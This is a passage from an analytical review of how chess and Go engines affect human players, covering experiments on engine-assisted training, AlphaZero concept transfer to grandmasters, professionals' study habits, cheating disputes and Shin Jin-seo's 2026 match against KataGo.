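The gap is the difference between the two moves in centipawns. The difficulty is one bit if the moves are equally good, about 0.45 bits if the best move is ten centipawns better, and close to zero if it is far better. Barthelemy added up the difficulty over each side's first ten moves and found totals between 2.6 and 17.2 bits for the 960 starting positions, with standard chess close to the average. People took longer to move in positions with higher totals. A researcher could use these totals to compare a player's standard and Freestyle games at equal difficulty.

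There seems to be no published study from 2025 or 2026 that compares elite players' opening moves with and without preparation. The available figures come from *Chess960 GOAT KO Stats*, in which a hobbyist, Ferdy, analysed the slow games of an elite Chess960 knockout tournament. Every player lost less than about 18 centipawns a move on average over the first ten moves, which suggests that leading players can find reasonable opening moves without preparation. Ferdy gives no matching figures for the same players in standard chess, so the analysis doesn't show how much worse they play without it.

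Time limits make such comparisons difficult. The final event of the 2025 series began with games of ten minutes a player plus five seconds a move, and its knockout games allowed 30 minutes plus 15 seconds a move, according to ChessBase's *Sindarov beats Carlsen and Caruana*. Players would make more mistakes at these speeds in any kind of chess.

Engine evaluations of unfamiliar positions also need to be treated with care. After a shallow search, Stockfish gave White an advantage of 5.89 pawns, more than the value of a rook, in one of the 960 starting positions. After a somewhat deeper search, its highest evaluation for any of them was about 1.16. A study based on quick engine checks could therefore mark sound opening moves as mistakes. After a deep search, the evaluation still favoured White in 959 of the positions, and White's average advantage across all 960 was 0.33 pawns. A fair comparison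 would therefore have each player take both colours from the same position.

A study could use Chess960, in which the starting position of the pieces is shuffled, to test the first part of an independent standpoint, playing well in unfamiliar positions with the engine off. Hardly any elite Chess960 games date from before engines, so the study would have to compare players who grew up with engines to older players. If the younger players rely more on memory, as the replacing account predicts, their accuracy should fall further than the older players' when the pieces are shuffled. But older players may find it harder to work out a strange position at the board because of their age, so the study would also need to compare the two groups in standard games after both had run out of preparation.

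## Controlled experiments on learning from and following engines

In their Lichess data, Riedl and Bogert had to separate the effect of engine feedback from that of motivation. Experimenters can avoid this problem by assigning engine help at random. They can also measure how well people play with the engine's help, how well they play later without it, and how often they reject its wrong advice. Help that improves one of these can leave the others unchanged or make them worse.

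### Practising with a button that reveals the best move

Stefanos Poulidis, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani gave chess club members engine help for 12 weeks and published the results in 2025 as *Self-Regulated AI Use Hinders Long-Term Learning*. The 216 participants had all trained for at least a year, and about half were 18 or younger, according to Glessmer (2026), in *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)*. Their coaches invited them and reminded them to practise. The researchers paid each player $10 plus bonuses of up to $150.

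Alongside their usual lessons, the players played training games against an engine set to their level. When a position offered an important opportunity, the program told the player that there was a best move to find, but not what it was. After the player moved, the program either confirmed that the move was best or showed the best move and explained why it mattered.

Everyone received these alerts. One group, chosen at random, also had a button they could press at any time to see the best move, the idea behind it and a likely continuation. The button was the only difference between the groups, as Poulidis explains in *AI-Enabled Chess Training*.

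After 12 weeks, the players without the button had improved by 64 per cent and those with it by 30 per cent. INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning*, which Poulidis wrote, adds that the players with the button did better during the training games, as one would expect, but worse in tests without help. The other group eventually caught up in the training games too. Tests some weeks after the training ended still showed a difference, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning?*

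Players pressed the button about five times a game in the first week and 11 times in the last. They knew this was bad for them. One told the researchers that the button wouldn't win him games against people. When the researchers asked what kind of training they would choose in future, 40 per cent of that group chose training with no tips, the most common answer.

The players with the button also completed 24 per cent fewer training games, and many said that using it made their successes less satisfying. Less practice probably explains part of the difference in learning. If improvement were proportional to the number of games, 24 per cent fewer games would have reduced the 64 per cent gain to about 49 per cent. The rest of the gap, from 49 to 30 per cent, would then have to come from what the players did during their games.

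Poulidis and the Bastanis traced the loss to asking for help in positions that were difficult for a player but within reach. Asking in very easy positions, or in ones far beyond the player's ability, did little harm. This is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the comparison between groups, because the players chose when to ask. Those who asked in difficult but manageable positions may have been less inclined to work hard in general.

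Both groups saw the engine's best moves with explanations, but only players with the button could look at them before choosing a move. The result therefore supports the idea that players learn more from an engine when they commit to their own judgment before seeing the engine's.

Even the players with the button improved more than club members who never used the program, so the experiment does not show that easy access to an engine destroys skill. This second comparison was not randomized, and the people who joined may have been keener, but it gives no sign that the button made anyone worse than before.

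Professionals resemble the group with the button, since they study with engines that can show them any move at any time. Stronger players in the trial also overused the button, so skill alone is probably not enough protection. Players who had spent more hours a week on chess before the trial lost much less, but still lost something. Professionals spend far more time on the game than any club member, so their loss may be even smaller, though the trial doesn't show whether it would disappear.

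### Good advice at one move, mistakes at the next

Revealing a move can have an effect within a single game. *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do?*, by Poulidis, Ge and colleagues, describes another experiment, in which about 300 players from 55 countries played full games under three conditions. In some games, an engine revealed the best move at certain critical moments. In others, it marked such moments as critical but didn't suggest a move. In the rest, the players had no help. The participants ranged from amateurs to professionals, and 36 held master titles.

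Revealing the move improved that decision the most, but players made more mistakes and took longer to decide over the next few moves, which they played without help. An alert improved the immediate decision less, but the moves that followed were better. Players did better overall with either kind of help than with none.

Poulidis and colleagues think players who receive a move stop thinking, and then have to continue a plan they didn't form. Another possible cause is that the engine's best move leads to positions people find hard to play. An engine rates a move by assuming that both sides will continue well, and a person may not.

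Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*, built an assistant that takes this into account. They trained a neural network on 256 million positions from Lichess games to predict what a player of a given rating would do and how the game would end. The assistant then looks for the move with the greatest

benefit = expected result after the suggested move − expected result if the player chooses

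where a win counts as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0, and the player makes all the later moves unaided.

In an invented example, a player rated 1200 can either sacrifice a knight for a winning attack or exchange queens and keep a small advantage. Stockfish rates the sacrifice higher. Players at that level score 0.48 on average after the sacrifice, because they usually mishandle the attack, and 0.62 after the exchange, so the assistant suggests the exchange. If the player would have scored 0.55 without advice, the exchange gains 0.07 and Stockfish's move loses 0.07.

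Narayanan and colleagues tested the assistant on 20 players in 600 games. Its moves significantly improved the results of weak and intermediate players, and worked about as well as Stockfish's for strong players. The difficulty of the resulting positions could therefore explain some of the mistakes that followed revealed moves in the experiment by Poulidis and colleagues, at least among weaker players. To separate the effects of the position and the player, a researcher could compare players who found the engine's move themselves with players of equal strength who were shown it in the same position. Any difference in their next few moves would have to come from the players.

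Both experiments measured play with help, so they don't show whether anyone became a better player. For professionals, the more relevant result is that strong players gained more than 70 per cent as much from an alert as from seeing the best move. Apparently, they could often find the move once they knew there was something to look for. Recognising such moments is part of playing well, and tournament players have to do it without alerts. If an engine marks every critical moment during practice, the player doesn't have to recognise them.

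### Do explanations help players learn?

If engines are poor teachers because they don't give reasons, adding reasons should help people play better on their own. *Leveraging Rationales to Improve Human Task Performance* (2020) describes a test of this with 68 people who knew the rules of chess but were not experts. On each of three days, they played three short games alone, three with help and three more alone. They always played White against Stockfish, from positions that White could win within a few moves. For help, some received only suggested moves, about 18 a day, and others received a reason with each suggestion. The reasons produced a statistically significant improvement in the moves people chose.

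This is some evidence for the building account, but it covers only three days and concerns near-beginners in simple positions. The reasons a program can generate for such positions would be obvious to a professional.

In the 12-week trial, the button explained the idea behind each move it revealed, but the players who had it still learned less. This suggests that explanations don't fully compensate when players can avoid the effort of finding a move. No group saw the moves without explanations, so the trial can't show whether the explanations reduced the loss in learning.

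Language models can answer follow-up questions, which older programs that explained moves could not, but players have to ask them. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), people with little skill at Othello, a board game in which players flip each other's discs, played with a conversational assistant and then without it. One participant asked the assistant where to move and then typed only "now?" four times, without ever describing the board or asking for a reason.

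The study gives four players' ratings of their own success on a seven-point scale. In the final round without the assistant, two players' ratings fell, from 6 to 1 and from 7 to 2, while one stayed the same and one rose. Self-ratings from four people are weak evidence, but they suggest that some players notice how much they depended on the assistant only once it is gone.

No published experiment seems to have measured whether a language model's explanations improve the unaided play of chess or Go professionals. Such an experiment would need one group that sees the engine's moves with explanations and another that sees the same moves without them, since professionals can learn a good deal from moves alone.

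### Finding ideas inside AlphaZero

The best evidence that professionals can learn from engines comes from an experiment in which grandmasters studied ideas taken from AlphaZero. Earlier, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) had found that many human chess concepts could be read from the network's internal activity, although it was trained without human games. The 2021 preprint of that paper ended with the question of whether researchers could also learn something new from the network.

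In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) examined a different network that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85 per cent accuracy in its early layers, but with only 50 to 65 per cent accuracy in deeper layers. The deeper layers may encode concepts that people have no names for, or familiar ones in a form that is harder to detect.

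In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for ideas of the first kind. When AlphaZero examines a position, each layer of its network produces a long list of numbers called activations. Schut and colleagues treated a concept as a list of weights, one per activation. Multiplying each activation by its weight and adding the results gives a score for how strongly the concept is present.

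To find the weights, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with inferior lines from the same search. They required

weights · activations in the preferred line ≥ weights · activations in the inferior line

at every step, where the dot stands for multiplying and adding up. If a plan works by avoiding something, the inequality is reversed. Among the weights that met these conditions, they looked for those with the smallest total size, which sets most of them to zero and keeps the concept simple.

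For example, suppose a layer had only three activations, with values of 2, 1 and 0 in the preferred line and 1, 1 and 3 in the inferior one. Weights of 1, 0 and 0 would give scores of 2 and 1, so they would meet the condition. A real layer has thousands of activations, and the condition has to hold along whole sequences of moves and for several inferior lines at once.

Schut and colleagues looked for concepts in positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, preferred different moves. The two versions differed in what AlphaZero had learned late in its training, which was less likely to be elementary.

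They then filtered the candidates, first by checking whether another program could learn each concept. They took an early version of AlphaZero that chose the final version's move in fewer than 20 per cent of the concept's test positions, trained it on other examples of the concept, and tested it again. It improved much more than when they trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates.

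Next, they checked whether each concept was new. They tried to reconstruct its weights from activation patterns from grandmasters' games, and then from those from AlphaZero's own games. They kept the concept only if AlphaZero's games always gave the closer match. This removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining concepts, so only about one candidate in 57 passed both checks. A concept that passes is rare in human games as AlphaZero represents them, but some grandmaster may still have thought of it.

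### Four world champions and 13 concepts

Schut and colleagues tested the concepts on four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. The players first solved puzzles without help, then saw the same puzzles with the lines AlphaZero had calculated, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. Each player worked on three or four concepts, with about four puzzles per concept at each stage. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

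| Grandmaster | Before seeing AlphaZero's lines | Afterwards, on new puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

All four improved, and they can't have done so by remembering answers, because the puzzles in the last stage were new. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept.

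Schut and colleagues give this average a standard error of 0.12, which seems too small. Eight rises, three ties and two falls add up to a net gain of 11 puzzles, so the standard error across concepts must be at least 0.3. That puts the average gain less than three standard errors above zero, rather than the seven implied by the published figure. Chance is still an unlikely explanation, but the evidence is weaker than it first appears and comes from only four people.

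The lack of a control group is a bigger problem. In the second stage, each player saw a dozen or more positions in which the natural move was wrong. A world champion might conclude that the puzzles reward strange moves, and then look for such moves in the last stage without having learned any particular concept. Schut and colleagues accept that this may have contributed but think top players are less susceptible to it because they search for unusual ideas anyway.

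Schut and colleagues could have checked where the gain came from by showing some of the grandmasters AlphaZero's solutions for unrelated concepts. If those players had improved as much on the final puzzles as the others, the gain would have come from a general lesson. The researchers made a similar comparison when they trained the early version of AlphaZero, but not with people.

### Could the grandmasters say what they had learned?

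One puzzle shows what stating an idea would involve. The grandmaster put a bishop on e3, a natural square for it. AlphaZero first put the bishop on g5, where it provoked Black into advancing a pawn to h6, and only then retreated to e3. This detour makes a sacrifice possible a few moves later, in which White gives up the queen, worth nine pawns, for a knight and a bishop worth six together. White is better after the sacrifice because the pawn on h6 leaves Black's king exposed, but would be lost if the pawn had not moved.

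A player who understood the plan could say that it depends on the pawn, and predict that the evaluation would drop sharply if the pawn went back to its original square. This is the second of the three abilities that make up an independent standpoint. Schut and colleagues didn't test it, although doing so would have taken only one more question per puzzle. On the concept behind this puzzle, the grandmaster went from none of four correct to two of four.

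The players never saw a name or description of any concept, and nobody tested whether they could supply one. They did write comments on their thinking, and one explained that a quiet queen move stopped an enemy knight, protected a pawn and prepared a pawn advance that he called "not natural". These are good reasons for that move, but they don't identify what the puzzle shared with the others on the same concept. Schut and colleagues wrote the concept descriptions themselves, and admit that it isn't clear exactly what unites the examples.

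The experiment therefore shows only part of what Hills's account of understanding requires. The players could apply something they had learned to a new case, but it is unknown whether they could have explained it. Much of a grandmaster's own judgment is hard to put into words, so the missing explanation doesn't mean that they were merely imitating.

*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, mentions players who named AlphaZero's move but didn't choose it. They had found the move but underrated it, so their error was one of judgment rather than calculation. If seeing AlphaZero's lines corrected such choices, the engine improved the players' judgment without explaining the moves in words.

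Of these experiments, Schut and colleagues' applies most directly to professionals, but it differs from their ordinary training. The researchers sorted the puzzles by concept and removed almost everything that another program couldn't learn. A professional studying at home sees positions one at a time, unsorted and unfiltered, and has to notice without help that a move in today's game resembles one from last month.

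AlphaZero also supplied the answers that counted as correct, so a player who had learned one of its mistakes would have received credit for it, as in the studies of Go records.

### Rejecting wrong advice

To find out whether people can catch an engine's mistakes, researchers have to give them some bad advice. *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (2020) proposes doing this in chess, with advisers that may be trying to make the player lose. The paper notes that a player in a nearly hopeless position will follow any advice because he expects to lose without it, so his choice doesn't show whether he can tell good advice from bad. It suggests repeatedly asking players how likely they think they are to win, and comparing their answers with whether the advice changes their moves.

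That paper is a plan and reports no results. There seems to be no published experiment in which chess or Go professionals received engine advice that was sometimes wrong, so the nearest evidence comes from other tasks.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) describes an experiment, not involving a game, in which an AI system gave advice based on several kinds of data. A quarter of the advice was wrong. Some participants saw only the overall advice, while others also saw what each kind of data suggested, a written explanation, or both.

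| | Overall advice only | With both additions |
|---|---|---|
| Followed correct advice | 67.8% | 77.4% |
| Rejected wrong advice | 43.8% | 35.4% |
| Responded correctly overall | 61.8% | 66.9% |

People who saw more information made better decisions overall, but they caught fewer of the system's mistakes. They were more willing to follow all of its advice, most of which was correct. Their ability to tell correct advice from wrong advice hardly changed. With only the overall advice, people rejected wrong advice 11.6 percentage points more often than correct advice, and with both additions the difference was 12.8 points.

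The overall gain therefore depended on how reliable the system was. At these rates, the additions would have made decisions worse if fewer than about 47 per cent of the recommendations had been correct. Engines are far more reliable than that, so an explanation that makes players more trusting would usually improve their moves. It could also make them less likely to notice when the engine is wrong.

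This result may not carry over fully to professional players, because they can test an explanation. If a move is explained as trapping a bishop, a grandmaster can check whether the bishop can escape. Expertise may also change how people respond to advice. Bayer, Gimpel and Markgraf (2022), in *The Role of Domain Expertise in Trusting and Following Explainable AI*, found that people who knew more about the subject trusted an AI adviser less, and that explanations mattered more to them than to novices.

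However, lower trust does not necessarily mean better detection, so an experiment on professionals would also have to count false alarms, as *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* does.

It would also have to account for how rarely engines are wrong. Suppose a professional objects to 40 per cent of an engine's wrong moves and 10 per cent of its correct ones. If a quarter of the moves are wrong, as in the experiment, about 57 per cent of his objections will be justified. If only one move in 100 is wrong, about 4 per cent will be, although he is just as good at telling wrong moves from correct ones. With that engine, he would soon learn that his objections are nearly always mistaken, and he might stop checking its moves. An experiment with many planted errors could show what professionals can detect, but it would probably overestimate how often they object to a real engine in training.

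## What professionals say and how they train

Shin Jin-seo still objects to some of KataGo's moves. Nate Morse mentions in Lantz's *go lives* that Shin recorded commentaries on his world championship games for Baduk TV. In some of them, Shin said that a move KataGo recommended was a mistake and gave the move he thought correct. The report is second-hand, and Morse doesn't explain how Shin checked his objections or how often he was right. It is still relevant because the replacing account predicts that professionals will get worse at noticing an engine's mistakes. Shin's game records would not show whether he can notice them, and evidence of such habits comes mainly from interviews.

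The best collection of interviews is Michelle Kim's feature *AI is rewiring how the world's best Go players think*, published in MIT Technology Review in February 2026. Griffin (2026) reprinted it as *A decade after AlphaGo AI trained Go players are all thinking alike*, which is a stronger claim than the interviews support.

### Lee Sedol and the answer key

Lee told Michelle Kim that he had learned Go as an art, and that "if you copy your moves from an answer key, that's no longer art". He retired in 2019, three years after losing to AlphaGo. He used to inspire fans by advancing the game's techniques, and he no longer saw a reason to play. The Blue Roof's *Lee Se-dol, Go Champion, Looks Back on Defeating AI* quotes his memoir, where he similarly asks what a professional is for in a game with a "predetermined answer". He does credit AlphaGo with moves that convention had kept people from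 considering.

Lee objects that players no longer think of the moves themselves, but he doesn't claim that the moves have become worse. According to the South Korean newspaper Financial News, he said at a forum in Seoul in September 2026 that the difference between himself and Shin was one of "heaven and earth" and that he would now need handicap stones to play Shin. He attributed the gap to the enormous progress of AI. That can't be the whole explanation, because Lee is 43 and stopped competing seven years ago, while Shin is 26 and trains full time. Comparing Shin with Lee in his best years would be more informative.

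Lee is more cheerful about engines when he speaks for technology companies and their associations. In *8 years later*, on Google's website, Lee (2024) wrote that students can learn far more by studying games that AI has played. At a Korea Artificial Intelligence Association lecture in December 2025, he said that humans were the ones trapped by fixed ideas, because their teachers had forbidden moves that AI plays without hesitation, Asia Business Daily reported. In March 2026 he demonstrated a start-up's software and suggested that AI could make Go easier to take up, according to Kim Hyun-dong's *Can't stop AI in Go*.

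These hosts had an interest in optimism, which is a reason to discount Lee's tone. But his statements are compatible with the memoir, because a student can learn faster from engine games and still have no part in inventing the moves. At the start-up's event, Lee also admitted that he had never played AI on even terms since retiring and had lost to it with a two-stone handicap. The admission is more believable because he had little to gain from making it.

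Nostalgia is harder to correct for. Ke Jie told a Chinese outlet in 2021 that he found the same openings "very tiring and painful to watch", and counts of corner patterns support what he said about repetition. Lee's account of the time before engines is less well supported, because professionals copied one another then too, and Beheim and colleagues found that Lee's own openings followed current trends unusually closely. He may still have thought harder about the moves he copied than players do now, but his memory is weak evidence of that.

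### Shin Jin-seo on imitation and understanding

Shin stressed in a July 2026 interview with the newspaper Busan Ilbo that AI is something to understand rather than imitate. Every morning he opens KataGo, looks at the blue spot that marks its preferred move, and rearranges the stones to find out why it is there. Before a match he spends most of his waking hours on this, which he calls "almost like an ascetic practice". Yangcheng Evening News's *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打* (2026) reports that he spends more than ten hours a day with AI.

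But Shin also told Michelle Kim that his game has changed a lot because he has to follow the engine's directions "to some extent". Even a player who wants to understand every move may have to memorise many of them to keep up with his rivals. Shin relies on preparation too. After KataGo surprised him with its third move in the first game of their 2026 match, he said all his preparation had come to nothing.

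Shin Jin-seo's match rate with AI can't show whether he memorised a move or worked it out, because both count the same. A 2022 study by the Korean Baduk League found that 37.5 per cent of his moves matched AI's, compared with an average of 28.5 per cent for all players. These figures aren't comparable with the 40 per cent that Minkyu Shin and colleagues found for professionals in general, because the latter study used only the first 60 moves of each game, where players match engines more easily.

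Shin may understand the engine's choice and still reject it. Morse thinks that in the last game of the KataGo match, Shin knowingly gave up small amounts of value to keep the position simple. Each such move lowers the rate at which his moves match the engine's, although it takes more judgment than copying the engine.

Lee said at the Seoul forum that a player who understands about three out of ten AI moves can be top-ranked. He didn't explain how he would count a move as understood, so the number is only an impression. If it is roughly right, the best professionals often study moves whose reasons they don't understand. Nam Chi-hyung, a professor of Go at Myongji University, likewise told Michelle Kim that top players can emulate AI's moves but haven't yet deduced the general principles behind them.

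Lee thinks this is changing. He said that after several years of study, players understand much more and have begun to play human Go again. Morse has a similar impression of the top players, but neither man competes at that level now. Their claim implies that the best players depart from the engine's moves more often than they did a few years ago without getting weaker. Researchers could check this by repeating the 2022 study and also measuring how much each departure weakens the player's position. If the departures are deliberate, they should do little damage or lead to positions that opponents handle badly.

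### One study session, from first guess to accepted number

Morse describes studying as testing his theories against KataGo. He might guess that a certain move will score half a point better, find that it scores three points worse, and try to work out why. The strong amateur who replied to Karlsson adds a useful step, playing out the move that seems to refute the engine's choice. The following session combines their methods, with invented details.

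A player reviews one of her games with the engine's evaluations hidden. At one point Black can either defend a group or cut two white groups apart. She prefers to defend because she thinks White would capture the cutting stone in a ladder. Before revealing the evaluations, she writes down that defending should be half a point better than cutting.

KataGo rates the cut three points higher. In the continuation on the screen, White gives way on one side instead of playing the ladder, so she plays the ladder herself and lets the engine answer for Black. The cutting stone runs across the board and escapes by reaching a black stone near the far corner. She had seen that stone but misread the ladder's path by one line.

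She can now check the reason without the engine by reading the ladder again. She decides that when a ladder seems to rule out a cut, she will follow it all the way to the far corner before giving up on the cut. To test her understanding of this case, she moves the far stone one line to the side and predicts that the cut will fail. When she runs KataGo again, its evaluation of the cut drops by 12 points, so she has reconstructed at least the main point of the engine's evaluation.

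Then she looks at Black's next move, where KataGo scores a quiet extension 0.4 points above her own choice. She plays out both lines, but no group dies and no ladder appears. After ten moves, Black has a little more territory in one line and a little more influence in the other. If each of the next five moves has three reasonable options, she would have to examine 3⁵ = 243 lines and evaluate the final position of each with the same judgment she is trying to correct, so she stops and accepts KataGo's number.

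Professionals probably often face engine judgments they can't explain. Morse says that at the highest level, engines beat people mostly because people's tiny losses slowly add up. Five mistakes of 0.2 points make a whole point, but he calls each one nearly unaccountable. A difference that small may also shrink or change sign if the engine searches longer, so the player can't be sure there is anything to explain.

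A player can read a tactic correctly and still misjudge what it means for the game. Morse once studied a game that KataGo had played against itself and concluded that the losing side had overlooked a clever move some 50 moves ahead. The person who had run the game still had the engine's figures, which showed that KataGo's search had found the move and that the losing side had allowed it because this was the most complicated way to try to avoid losing by a point.

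He considers some ways of using an engine unhealthy, because players who look at the answers first can't form a question, and those who assume the engine is right have no reason to ask one. In the 12-week chess trial, players likewise learned less if they could see the best move before choosing their own. Morse adds that weaker players have become far too confident that a move is correct once KataGo agrees with it. When he learned Go, he would guess after a game that another move might have been better and try it next time.

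The amateur who wrote to Karlsson says the extra work matters because slight changes nearby can make another move best, so someone who sees only the engine's chosen move can hardly guess where else it applies. He recommends the online broadcasts of Michael Redmond, who explores many variations and relates them to similar positions from his own experience. The broadcasts show that at least one professional can study this way, but they are poor evidence of how often professionals do so in private, because a broadcast needs explanations to hold its audience.

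### Intuition that a player can't explain

Kim Chae-young, one of the strongest women in Go, learned the game from her father, who was also a professional. She told Michelle Kim that when engines arrived she needed time "to abandon everything I had learned before", because the intuition she had built over the years had turned out to be wrong. She describes learning from AI as developing a gut feeling more than thinking rationally through each move.

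This is consistent with both accounts. Strong players have always relied on intuition, and a gut feeling that works in unfamiliar positions is judgment even if the player can't put it into words. The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's ideas got better at new puzzles without anyone naming the concepts for them. On the replacing account, Kim has replaced her own intuition with an approximate copy of KataGo's, including some of its mistakes. She couldn't feel the difference, and her results only partly show which account is right, because most of her opponents changed their play at about the same time.

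Players who train in similar ways can reach opposite conclusions. tuesdaybornwhale, who competes and regularly reviews games with an engine, thinks Go engines have had a minimal effect on human performance, based on his own experience and his reading of the data from Shin and colleagues. Neither he nor Kim can know how strong they would have become without an engine.

Interview answers also depend on who is interviewed. Professionals who hated studying with engines had a reason to leave, as Lee did, so those still competing are more likely to have learned to tolerate them. Retired players can speak more freely but have less recent experience. Interviews are good evidence of what players do all day and what they find confusing, but much weaker evidence that a routine improved someone's judgment.

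### Women and access to strong training

For decades, young professionals improved by studying under top male players and competing in circles that were hard for women to enter. Nam told Michelle Kim that women "never had access to that experience" and that AI has made their training conditions much better. Every player with an engine at home can get the same evaluations, regardless of who their friends and teachers are.

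Kim Chae-young also says that the top male players used to feel invincible to her. After analysing their games with an engine, she knows that they make mistakes and that not every move is brilliant. She is more independent in one sense, because she no longer takes a famous opponent's move on trust, but she relies on the engine to find the mistakes.

Griffin's reprint cites two results as signs of progress. In 2022 Choi Jeong became the first woman to reach the final of a major international tournament, where she lost to Shin. In 2024 Kim won the postseason playoffs of the Korean Go League as the only woman taking part. Two players' successes can't show that women as a group caught up, or that engines were the cause. Exceptional women had also beaten top men before strong engines existed. Rui Naiwei won the Guksu, one of South Korea's most prestigious titles, in 2000.

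A study of ratings could better test whether access is what matters. If it is, the rating gap between women and men should have been steady before 2017 and narrowed afterwards, especially for women who had the least contact with strong players. This is plausible because Gaessler and Piezunka found that early chess computers helped more in countries where human opponents were scarce.

In *Article*, a forum thread that Matovic (2026) started about the feature, chess enthusiast Uri Blass asks why the gap between women and men in chess hasn't narrowed in the same way. Another member, Graham Laight, suggests that there was more to correct in Go, because students in some countries used to live in their master's house. That would fit the access explanation, but neither offers figures.

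Sources also disagree about whether engines have narrowed the gaps between professionals in general. According to the feature, they have, because everyone can now perfect their opening moves. Lee said in Seoul that the gaps have widened because some professionals make much better use of AI. Blass's reasoning supports Lee, since players with better memories can learn more openings in the same time. Choi and colleagues found slightly larger gains at the bottom of the rankings than at the top, which supports the feature's view for opening play. Both views could be right if the gaps have narrowed among most professionals while Shin has moved further ahead.

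### Chess players who postponed the engine

Gukesh Dommaraju of India became world chess champion in December 2024, aged 18. His early coach, the grandmaster Vishnu Prasanna, had kept him away from engines until Gukesh was close to grandmaster strength. Gukesh had to calculate variations himself and defend his conclusions to a coach who could be wrong. He later used engines, as every elite player does, including to prepare for the championship match.

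The method makes sense because a child who can't look up the answer has to keep calculating until he finds one, and he learns how being unsure feels. The 12-week trial gives some independent support, but everyone in it got the engine's answer after each move. Its results therefore support delaying the engine by a minute, but are little evidence about delaying it by years.

Gukesh's career is weaker evidence for training without engines than it seems. Suppose that one promising junior in 50 trains this way and that it makes no difference to success. The chance that at least one of the next ten world-class players trained without engines would still be 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18 per cent. Journalists would ask that player about his training, but they don't interview the juniors who avoided engines and never became grandmasters. Most of Gukesh's rivals grew up with engines and reached nearly the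 same level. Gukesh was also exceptionally talented and worked very hard, and an unusually devoted coach might have succeeded with a different method.

His case does show that a player can reach the top after learning to calculate without engines, which matters for coaches who fear that any delay in using engines would ruin a career. A chess federation could test whether the delay helps by giving engines to some of its training groups a year or two later than to others and comparing how well the players calculate in unfamiliar positions.

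Other leading players describe engines as a source of ideas. Carlsen said AlphaZero had influenced his change of style. The grandmaster Matthew Sadler and his co-author Natasha Regan explained many of its ideas in *Game Changer* (2019). One is to advance the pawn at the edge of the board towards the enemy king, where it restricts the king for the rest of the game. Another is to give up material so that one's own pieces stay active and the opponent's don't.

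A reader can apply these principles to a new position, and Nam thinks Go players still lack principles of this kind. Chess may differ partly because its players already had words for an exposed king or an inactive piece. AlphaZero mostly gave those things more weight than people did. Carlsen and the two authors worked from its games without being able to consult the program, but Go professionals improved little on average while they had only AlphaGo's games. A few gifted players may have learned more from such games than the average shows.

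Players may also notice mainly what fits their own views. Garry Kasparov, famous for his attacking play, wrote in *Science* in 2018 that he was pleased to see that AlphaZero had a dynamic style like his own. He may well be right about its style, but it is hard to tell from a champion's account of an engine what he learned from it and what he already believed.

### Learned moves and supplied moves

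Cheating disputes test whether other experts can tell a player's own moves from an engine's. In December 2022 the Chinese professional Li Xuanhao beat Shin in the semi-final of the Chunlan Cup, an international tournament. Yang Dingxin, another leading Chinese professional, publicly accused Li of using an engine and challenged him to a series of games with electronic signals blocked. The Chinese Weiqi Association found no evidence that Li had cheated and suspended Yang for six months.

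Yang was one of the best players in the world and knew Li's play well. If he could mistake Li's own moves for an engine's, then expert impressions are unreliable evidence of cheating. They are equally unreliable evidence of understanding, because an observer who can't tell whether a move came from a hidden device probably can't tell whether the player memorised it beforehand or worked it out at the board.

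Match rates don't reliably reveal cheating, because a high rate is weaker evidence against a player who has learned more from engines. If each move were independent, a player who normally matches the engine on 28.5 per cent of moves would match it on 50 out of 100 in about five games out of a million. A player who normally matches it on 37.5 per cent, like Shin, would do so in about seven games in 1,000, so a busy professional could expect one such game every few years. Match rates vary even more in real games, because some contain long forced sequences in which every professional finds the engine's move.

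Comparing a player's games with their own other games works better, but it can also mislead. In 2018 the referee of an online European team championship disqualified an Italian amateur whose moves closely resembled those of the engine Leela. His accusers pointed out that his moves matched Leela's much less often in face-to-face games. His team appealed and won. A gap between someone's online and face-to-face play is suspicious, but nerves, time limits and the type of position can contribute to it.

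In 2020, a 13-year-old South Korean professional admitted to consulting an engine during an online tournament game, and the Korea Baduk Association suspended her for a year. Her admission proved that she had cheated, which a resemblance between her moves and an engine's could not have done. Her case also shows that suspicion is sometimes justified, and Morse calls cheating with engines "really prevalent" in online Go.

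The hardest cheating to detect would leave almost no trace in the moves. Strong chess players gained so much from a mere alert in the experiment by Poulidis and colleagues that an accomplice could probably help a professional a great deal with one signal a game, and the professional would find the move himself. The game Yang proposed, with all signals blocked, is a better test than any analysis of past moves because it removes outside help but not what a player has learned from an engine.

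## Contests with engines, and positions engines misjudge

In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo played three games in Seoul against KataGo, the engine he studies with every morning. He had two handicap stones in each. He lost the first game on 17 July, won the second by 4.5 points on 19 July and won the third by 11.5 points on 21 July. Professionals had played many casual games against engines online, but Nate Morse told Lantz that nobody had offered serious prize money for a match of this kind before. Shin received 250 million won and a car, Guancha reported.

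### The terms of the match

Shin had five hours for each game, then 30 seconds a move. KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not calculate during Shin's turns, according to Yangcheng Evening News's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). The second game lasted four hours and 50 minutes, and KataGo used at most about 50 minutes of that. It would have had nearly six times as long if it could also have calculated during Shin's turns, though it would have spent much of that time on replies Shin never played.

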